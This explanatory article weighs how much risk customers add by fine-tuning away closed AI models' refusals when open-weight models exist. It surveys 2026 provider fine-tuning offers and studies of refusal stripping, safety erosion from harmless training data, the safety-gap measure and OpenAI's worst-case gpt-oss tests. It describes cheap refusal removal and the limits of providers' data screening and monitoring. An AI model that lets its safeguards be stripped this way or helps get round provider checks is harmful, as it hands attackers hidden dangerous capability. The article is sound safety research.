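# How much risk does removing refusals from closed AI models add when open-weight models exist?

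## What is marginal risk, and what are the two sides comparing?

Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware. Several of these companies also let customers train a model further on their own data, which can remove the refusals. Researchers disagree about how much marginal risk this creates, meaning the risk something adds beyond what people could already do without it. Anyone can already download capable models, and people have removed the refusals from many of them, so a malicious user may have little to gain from a company's model without refusals. However, nobody outside the companies can download the strongest models.

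### Refusals, and what fine-tuning does to them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text. Later stages shape how it answers, and they include refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes the usual method, in which people rate the model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly.

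The simplest refusal training teaches a model either to comply or to decline, which works badly when the purpose of a question is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who might be planning a holiday show or building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that aims for a safe answer rather than a choice between complying and declining. Because this caution also comes from training, it is still in the model's weights.

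A model may be able to write malware but unwilling to do so. Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that below this limit the threat depends on what the model agrees to do and for whom.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most of it is mundane, such as training a model to draft contracts in a firm's house style or tidy up a hospital's medical notes. But a model's refusals are in its weights, which fine-tuning changes, so fine-tuning can remove them. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The model had guardrails against harmful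 requests, such as one for malware code. After a fine-tuning run that cost less than $0.20, it answered such requests and a wide range of other harmful ones, though nobody had trained it on those particular tasks. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning had uncovered behaviour the model was already capable of, rather than adding new behaviour. A stripped model is one whose refusals somebody has removed in this way.

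GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and a model that weak is not much of a threat even if it will write malware. The case is useful here only as an example of stripping a model's refusals.

### Who holds the weights

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from least to most open. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second they can use it through an app, at the third through their own software, and at the fourth they can also fine-tune it through the company's interface. At the fifth they can download the weights, and at the top two they also get the training data and code. People usually call the first four levels closed. So a closed model is one whose weights are private and which customers can use only through a service run by its provider or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

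Hosted fine-tuning is that fourth rung. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own servers, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving the weights. This gives the customer one of the main powers that come with an open-weight model, while the provider keeps the rest. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the paper behind the Stanford brief, concludes that hosted fine-tuning brings the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open ones.

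A provider that runs the training still has controls that the developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably exercise once people have copies. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that the provider can inspect and filter the data customers upload. Hadley notes that it can also update, restrict, or withdraw the model, and see who is using it for what.

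These protections are external safeguards, which work outside the model's weights and include filters on what users send and what the model returns, monitoring of accounts, and bans. Fine-tuning does not switch off a filter that runs as a separate program on the provider's machines, although Bengio and colleagues point out that external safeguards are imperfect against attackers trying to defeat them. Someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the filter out. A closed model stripped of its refusals may therefore still have a good deal of protection, while a stripped open-weight model has neither refusals nor external safeguards.

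*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Not everyone who has the files for the largest open-weight models can use them, because running and fine-tuning them takes serious hardware and expertise. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the danger from the most capable of these models mainly to well-resourced actors.

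### The six-step framework

The standard method for reasoning about marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They wrote it because people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open-weight language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. How alarming this is depends on how much the model adds to what people can already find, a comparison that many writers had left out. Analysts using the framework, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, take one type of misuse at a time and work through six steps.

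1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, describes how somebody would carry it out, and specifies who that somebody is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and will use different methods.
2. **Existing risk.** How much of this harm is there already, without open-weight models? Phishing and influence campaigns are both older than language models.
3. **Existing defences.** What stands in the way today? This covers technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
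4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** With the background in place, the analyst looks for what the model changes. It may only repeat what Wikipedia offers. It may produce phishing emails that existing filters catch whether a human or a machine wrote them. Or it may do something new, such as generating sexual images of a specific person, or producing abuse material in volumes that swamp the police.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defences do not stand still, and the analyst has to estimate how they will adapt, including with the help of AI.
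6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, for example how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. Only one study, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered all six steps. The gaps in the others were mostly in the comparison itself. A study of biological weapons described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with what is on the web, or examine what closed models would provide to someone who had bypassed their safeguards. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger.

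They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open-weight models raised the risk. Studies that never made the comparison are also not evidence that the marginal risk is low.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but fine-tuned image models let people with no skill make them of a chosen person on an ordinary laptop, and real victims had already come forward. The authors judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, attackers had already used automated tools for years, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first.

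That second verdict dates from February 2024 and rests on an assumption, identified in step six, that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could find previously undiscovered security flaws. The method is still sound, but the 2024 answer should not be applied to a 2026 model without repeating the analysis.

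### Turning the comparison round

The framework is normally used to judge whether releasing a model's weights would increase risk. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested versions with refusals disabled and versions trained further for dangerous skills, and compared them with existing open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3. On biological benchmarks, the tested versions matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open-weight models, which contributed to the decision to release.

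The dispute over closed models with refusals removed reverses this comparison. The analyst assesses the closed model and uses open-weight models as the baseline, the set of existing tools to measure marginal risk against. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for this by accepting baselines other than the status quo. They noted that customers can fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models too, and warned against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer. Whether open-weight models are a fair baseline is itself disputed.

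Several steps change when the comparison is reversed. Existing risk now includes everything people can do with open-weight models whose refusals have been removed, and everything they can do with the closed model while its refusals are intact, which is more than one might think. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the text of a phishing email is just an ordinary email, and that the malicious part is the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. A model with perfect refusals will still write the email, so removing them adds nothing to the risk of phishing.

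Evidence of marginal risk now has to come from the gap between the closed model and the best open-weight one. How much that gap matters depends partly on the capability lag, which is the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. An attacker can do less with an advantage that lasts three months than with one that lasts three years.

Defence differs because a provider can close a fine-tuning service in an afternoon, but a company cannot recall weights it has released. Narayanan and Kapoor also count monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models, since an investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account and does not have to judge each request as it arrives. They added in the same essay that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

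Suppose, for illustration, that a person with a search engine has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task. The best open-weight model with its refusals removed raises this to 10%, and a closed model with its refusals removed raises it to 12%. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when a model helps them. The closed model's uplift over the search engine is seven percentage points, but only the two points beyond what the open-weight model provides count towards its marginal risk. If the open-weight model raised the chance only to 6%, the same closed model would add six points instead of two.

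### The two sides

One side holds that removing refusals from a closed model adds little risk, because it gives the model no new abilities and a determined attacker can already run a capable open-weight model that refuses nothing. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, states this view most clearly. It argues that refusals were never a defence against an attacker with even a small budget, who can pay somebody to remove them from an open-weight model. Society should therefore focus on protecting the targets of attacks, such as social media and software. Refusals are still useful against casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants to harass a classmate, because such people use products as they are and will not install and modify a model.

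The other side argues that the best closed models can do things no open-weight model can, so removing their refusals gives people help they couldn't get from a download. On this view, comparing closed models with weaker ones leaves out the tasks that make the strongest models worrying. This side also points out that companies have cited refusals as a reason to regard their models as low-risk. It argues that refusals can't support that claim if a customer can remove them cheaply, whatever open-weight models are available.

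### Two questions that come apart

The complaint about assurance and the claim that stripping adds little address different questions, so the first does not answer the second. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. The claim that stripping adds little is about how much more harm a stripped closed model enables than the open-weight models already available. The answer depends on the misuse, the attacker and the date, and it can change overnight when somebody releases a better open-weight model. The complaint about assurance is about whether a particular argument for the safety of closed models still holds once a stripped model exists. If that argument has failed, a new open-weight release does not repair it.

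Removing refusals from a closed model that is no better than the best open-weight model adds almost no harm. But if the provider argued that the model was safe because it refuses dangerous requests, that argument fails once customers can remove the refusals. The provider may still be able to argue that the model offers nothing people don't already have, but this requires evidence about relative capability, which refusal rates don't provide. Another closed model might be far ahead of every open-weight one, with a provider that has never relied on refusals. Its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) rests on vetting customers and monitoring what they do. Removing the refusals doesn't undermine that safety case, but it could still add a lot of harm if the vetting and monitoring turn out to be poor.

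The two sides are closer on assurance than their tone suggests. Narayanan and colleagues advise against placing any trust in trained-in safeguards against catastrophic risks unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and the other side says nearly the same about refusals. They disagree more about added harm. Narayanan and colleagues write that attackers do not need state-of-the-art capabilities, but they are referring to scammers and propagandists. Their argument doesn't address misuse where the difference between a good model and the best one might decide whether an attack succeeds.

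## Which closed models can outsiders fine-tune, and what happens to their refusals?

The risk from removing refusals from closed models depends first on which models customers can fine-tune. In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues counted six companies that offered fine-tuning of their models or had announced plans to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. By early December 2026, OpenAI had closed fine-tuning to new customers, and neither OpenAI nor Google was offering its newest models for general fine-tuning.

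| Provider | Newest closed model on offer | Who can start training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Customers already using a fine-tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers in general |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude, version unclear | Enterprise customers |

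### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs, according to the timetable it published for developers. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, customers have also needed to have used a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days to start a new job. After 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start one.

OpenAI already offered few models for fine-tuning when it began winding down the service. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that only the GPT-4.1 models supported supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini supported reinforcement fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the second method, in which the customer supplies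 a program, called a grader, that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Some customers did get to fine-tune GPT-5. When OpenAI launched AgentKit, a set of tools for building AI agents, FutureCIO reported that reinforcement fine-tuning was generally available for o4-mini and in private beta for GPT-5. By May 2026, GPT-5 was still not on the public list of models that customers could fine-tune. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed it would add no new models during the wind-down. Self-serve customers therefore never got to fine-tune GPT-5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

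Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model, the original they started from. For many fine-tuned models, that date is close or has passed. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano as retired. Their fine-tuned versions were shut off too, including any whose refusals a customer had removed. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer, which it says is possible in some cases.

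OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was therefore seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". One developer, in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another elsewhere on the forum blamed a shortage of computing power. The reasons Sawers quotes don't include safety, so it would be a mistake to count the wind-down as a safety measure, although it reduces the number of people who can alter an OpenAI model.

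Customers who still want a custom model can use another provider or an open-weight model, which OpenAI's decision doesn't affect. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss says a few companies with specialist teams and their own GPU clusters are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing its weights.

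### What the other providers offer

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and sets its own terms for them. In April 2026, a month before OpenAI announced its wind-down, Microsoft expanded its offer to let customers train o4-mini from more than a dozen regions. In May, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to what it calls gated general availability (Microsoft, 2026). Customers need Microsoft's approval to use it, but then get the same support and service commitments as for other finished products. GPT-5 is the strongest OpenAI model offered for fine-tuning.

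Fine-tuned versions also last longer on Microsoft's service than on OpenAI's. davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of these two models. Microsoft would let existing customers keep training them until at least the end of September 2026, and would keep the fine-tuned versions running until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, training would continue until the base model retired, and fine-tuned versions would run for another year. A Microsoft schedule gave 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 models. If Microsoft keeps to it, some fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 will still be running in October 2027, nine months after OpenAI has switched off its own.

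Google has been moving in the opposite direction to OpenAI. In April 2026, no Gemini 3 model was open to supervised fine-tuning, and Google then planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer's post on Google's forum that month, asked what a business that relied on fine-tuned 2.5 Pro should do. In June, *Allowlist request* reported that the tuning menu still showed only 2.5 models and asked Google for special access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

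Access widened over the following months. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its worked example, and its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the same model for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google also offers preference tuning, in which customers supply pairs of answers and mark the better one in each pair. Customers can use some of these methods in sequence, for example by running reinforcement learning on a model they have already tuned with examples.

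Flash models are the faster, cheaper Gemini models, and Gemini 3.8 is a generation behind Gemini 4. Google made three Gemini 4 models generally available between 10 and 18 November. Google Cloud described each model's features in detail but did not list tuning among them.

There is much less information about Anthropic. Sawers mentioned in passing in May 2026 that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, but did not name the versions. The versions are important because access limited to an old, small Claude model would matter far less than access that included Anthropic's best model.

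Microsoft's service also offers Ministral-3B, a model from the French developer Mistral. Microsoft reports that the property company CoStar fine-tuned it to run home searches because it was small, quick and cheap. Microsoft groups Ministral-3B with its open-source models, so it doesn't add to the list of closed models that customers can fine-tune.

Selected customers can also get a more compliant model without fine-tuning. Google sells versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon "for cyber" to organisations it has approved for defensive security work. Their technical names include the word "permissive", which suggests that they decline fewer security requests than the ordinary versions. OpenAI also has a cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it will retire in February 2027. It advises users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, so access evidently differs between customers.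 The provider decides who gets these models, and they can be much more capable than the ones it opens to fine-tuning.

The closed models that outsiders can fine-tune are therefore mostly small or more than a year old. This limits the risk that removing their refusals could add, and how much it does so depends on how these models compare with the best open-weight models.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

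Someone can cheaply strip a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and customers can also weaken refusals without meaning to. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them. Both models then answered more harmful requests than before, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a more careful study from Canada's National Research Council, examined how large the effect was and whether it could be measured reliably. The researchers used two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion weights) and Mistral-7B (about seven billion). They trained each model on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using versions that left out anything about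 safety. Each collection had 14,624 pairs.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. Together with a follow-up experiment, this gave them 150 fine-tuned copies.

They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should decline, ten in each of 44 categories. The categories include hate speech, help with crimes, and medical or legal advice that a model isn't qualified to give. A separate model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the score is the fraction of answers that did.

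Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for both models on both datasets. More passes through the data either raised it further or left it at that higher level. Other researchers have found a similar effect with more specialised material. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on school maths problems made a Llama 2 model less safe.

The scores also varied between runs that should have been equivalent. In the most extreme case, Llama copies trained on the same data for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed. On a test of 440 requests, that is a difference of about 40 harmful requests answered or declined by chance. If a company trained one model with each of two methods for protecting refusals, a five-point gap between their scores could be due to the seed rather than the method. The same problem affects any safety argument that relies on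 a single test.

Some of the variation came from the test rather than the training. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times, the scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one example, they asked a fine-tuned Llama model to write something cruel about Asian students. On one attempt it told the user to be ashamed of asking, and on another it wrote that such students were an enemy and a threat to the nation.

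To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment. They kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had produced itself, then trained it on those. The training procedure was the same, but the content was no longer new to the model, and its refusals weakened much less. With one dataset, the model became slightly safer after the first pass, though it ended a little less safe than it started. Fraser and colleagues concluded that most of the loss in safety comes from new content rather than from the training process itself. However, customers usually fine-tune a model to teach it new content.

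A higher SORRY-Bench score doesn't always mean that a model has become more dangerous, because the benchmark counts even feeble help as compliance. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one Llama copy produced a vague sentence about the economy, which the judging model marked as compliance. Fraser and colleagues therefore also used a Google tool to measure how offensive the answers were. After training on one of the datasets, the Mistral model's answers to hate-speech requests became more offensive on average, and the most offensive ones became much worse. The Llama model complied more often after the same training, but its answers were about as offensive as before.

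### The different result for GPT-4o mini

Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the study on a closed model, GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each training job cost between $17 and $38. In contrast to the earlier result, the fine-tuned versions answered fewer harmful requests on average than the original model, but scores varied widely between runs.

Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI had built protections into the service, but they couldn't see whether these worked during training or when the model answered. They called these steps appropriate and responsible, but noted that the protections made it impossible to measure what fine-tuning alone does to a closed model. The improvement was also incomplete, because although the fine-tuned versions declined most harmful requests, some of the answers they did give were nastier than anything the original model had written in the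 tests, including a death threat against a voter.

OpenAI may have stopped fine-tuning from accidentally eroding refusals at some point between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but the evidence comes from one small closed model, two harmless datasets and one English-language benchmark. The experiment on GPT-4o mini also covered only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Microsoft's offer for GPT-5 is reinforcement fine-tuning, which changes a model by a different process. And because Fraser and colleagues uploaded nothing harmful, we can't tell from their result how the service would have handled somebody who was trying to remove refusals.

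Weakening a model's refusals by accident also affects different people than removing them deliberately. If a tutoring company fine-tunes a model on its lesson notes and the model becomes more likely to discuss self-harm methods, the students who use it are at risk, and the company may not know that the model has changed. The students wouldn't have downloaded an open-weight model instead, so the added risk to them should be judged against the same product before fine-tuning.

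### How providers protect a fine-tuning service

Providers can intervene at several points, first by choosing which customers can fine-tune. OpenAI limited o4-mini fine-tuning to organisations with verified accounts, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Microsoft can also reject applicants through its approval process for GPT-5. Account checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, but they can't reveal what an approved customer intends to do.

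Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI screens uploaded training data for explicitly harmful examples. This catches crude attempts, but Henderson and colleagues concluded that screening for harmful content was not enough alone, and that no protection available in early 2024 could guarantee that a customer wouldn't end up with a harmful model.

A provider can also test the finished model before handing it over. The log of one of Fraser and colleagues' training jobs shows that after training ended, OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before enabling it. Such a test can catch erosion whatever its cause, including erosion the customer never noticed. But a model whose answers vary between attempts may pass by chance, so repeating the test makes it more reliable.

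Once the model is in use, the provider can monitor what people ask it. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI emailed them to say that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, which its terms forbid. The cause was almost certainly the ten SORRY-Bench questions that ask a model to promote political beliefs. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and used the remaining 430. It is encouraging that OpenAI's monitoring detected a handful of unusual requests from a paying customer, but it misclassified safety research as campaigning.

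Monitoring is harder when the customer is a business with thousands of users, because the provider receives all their requests from one account. On 11 November 2026 Google made a partial remedy generally available for Gemini. A company that builds on Gemini can attach an anonymous label for each user to that user's requests, so Google can trace a violation to one person without having to act against the company's whole project. Sending the labels is optional, though, and a company set up for misuse would have no reason to send them.

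## Does removing refusals make a model more capable?

When a customer gets past these protections and removes a closed model's refusals, the model can become far more useful to an attacker without learning anything. People who think this adds little risk often point out that the model could already write the malware or explain the experiment, and now does so when asked. Experiments largely support their claim that the model has learned nothing.

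### What a model knows and what it will say

A model's capability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, such as working out why a virus culture failed. Its willingness is how often it does such tasks when asked. Refusal training is meant to reduce willingness, so removing refusals should restore it and leave capability unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also give a model new capabilities. A customer could use the same fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals and to train it in a specialist subject, but only the specialist training would make it more capable.

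Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes those capabilities appear to have changed, and a little more training can bring them back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, quotes this work. If refusal training works this way, it hides a model's hazardous knowledge without deleting it.

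### A measure that combines the two

The best way to measure how dangerous a stripped model is would be to ask it realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, knew of no such test, and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. Working at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

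effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous questions × rate of compliance

The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge that could help someone cause harm, but they are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also guarded against refusals by recording which of the four options a model rated most probable, rather than its written reply.

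The compliance figure comes from a different set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automated judge decided whether the model complied with each one.

Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers for a single model before and after somebody removes its refusals:

| | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
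| Refusals intact | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Refusals removed | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The product is 19 times higher, although the model's knowledge has not changed. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two products the safety gap, which is 0.54 here.

They then measured this gap in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing refusals made no significant difference to accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the altered ones. The original 70-billion-weight model was the exception, complying much more often than the others.

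For most of the original models, the product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. For the stripped models, it grew with size, and at 95% compliance it would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. Someone testing only the original models might have concluded that the largest was no more dangerous than the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

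Both model families are open-weight and had fairly basic safety training. But if the pattern also holds for closed models, refusals hold back the most capability in the strongest models, which providers have mostly kept out of their fine-tuning services.

### What multiple-choice accuracy leaves out

A model that knows nothing can still score well above zero on this measure. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so such a model would score 0.24 if it complied 95% of the time. It could score higher still, because some answers can be guessed from how the options are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so the smallest Llama model's score of 55% is not much evidence of biological knowledge.

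To measure knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Dombrowski and colleagues used the ordinary test, so their results are better evidence that removing refusals leaves accuracy unchanged than of how much any model knows.

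Factual knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools over many steps. A model could score 85% on the test and still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

Multiplying the two figures is also a problem because they come from different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. A score of 0.57 is useful for comparing versions of a model, but it doesn't mean there is a 57% chance that the model helps somebody build a weapon.

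### Whether removal damages a model

If removing refusals also made a model worse at everything else, attackers would gain less than the compliance figures suggest. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this by asking models 100 harmless trivia questions requiring written answers and having another model rate the responses. When they removed refusals by fine-tuning, the answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Multiple-choice scores did not show this loss. Another method of removing refusals left the written answers about as good as before.

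OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss with little loss of capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

Skilled people with full control of the weights, at least, seem able to remove refusals without making the model less capable. A customer of a hosted service has less control over the training and might end up with a worse model. However, the largest models in the FAR.AI study lost the least capability, so it would be unwise to rely on this loss to protect the most capable closed models.

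### How developers test without refusals

AI developers distinguish between capability and willingness in their own safety testing. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester doesn't learn how well it could have answered. Developers therefore sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request. A company may have to build this version specially, because it may have trained the model to refuse at the same time as it trained everything else (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*).

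Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish results for both the helpful-only and finished versions of a model. The helpful-only results help estimate the harm an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and the finished version's results show how well the safeguards work. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, they think a company may be able to sell access to it with suitable restrictions, but that the company should develop highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune it.

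In a March 2025 survey of company practice, few companies reported test results for versions of a model both with and without refusals. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but didn't say how often it still refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as having no guardrails, yet the models kept refusing. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported dangerous-capability tests only on the finished model. Customers could fine-tune that model with no restrictions on their training data, so the published results did not cover versions they could have made.

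These practices are more than a year old, and companies may have changed them since. Even so, a low test score from a model that refuses may reflect its refusals rather than a lack of ability.

### What happened when OpenAI also trained for dangerous skills

Removing refusals is only part of what a determined attacker might do to a model, so OpenAI's researchers also tried to teach gpt-oss dangerous skills. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. After removing refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, they trained it with access to a web browser to be as capable as possible in biology, and separately trained it in cybersecurity.

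They compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3. They used four tests:

| Biology test | What it covers | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
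| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in procedures that are not online | Clearly better than all three |

The trained version beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. Across those four, the trained version averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

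Refusals can completely hide a model's abilities. On the test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version scored above the experts' result of about 20%. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser, so new biological skill accounts for a smaller share. Even after extra training for the task, the model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

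In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had not refused any of the tests. Most of these were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of these puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for somebody searching public code for flaws, but would be risky for an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

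They also tried five simulated computer networks, where the model had to chain many steps. Without hints, every model they tested, including o3, scored zero. The models failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, rather than because they lacked hacking knowledge. Training on hacking puzzles did not fix this.

OpenAI based its release decision on a threshold it calls High capability. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after the extra training.

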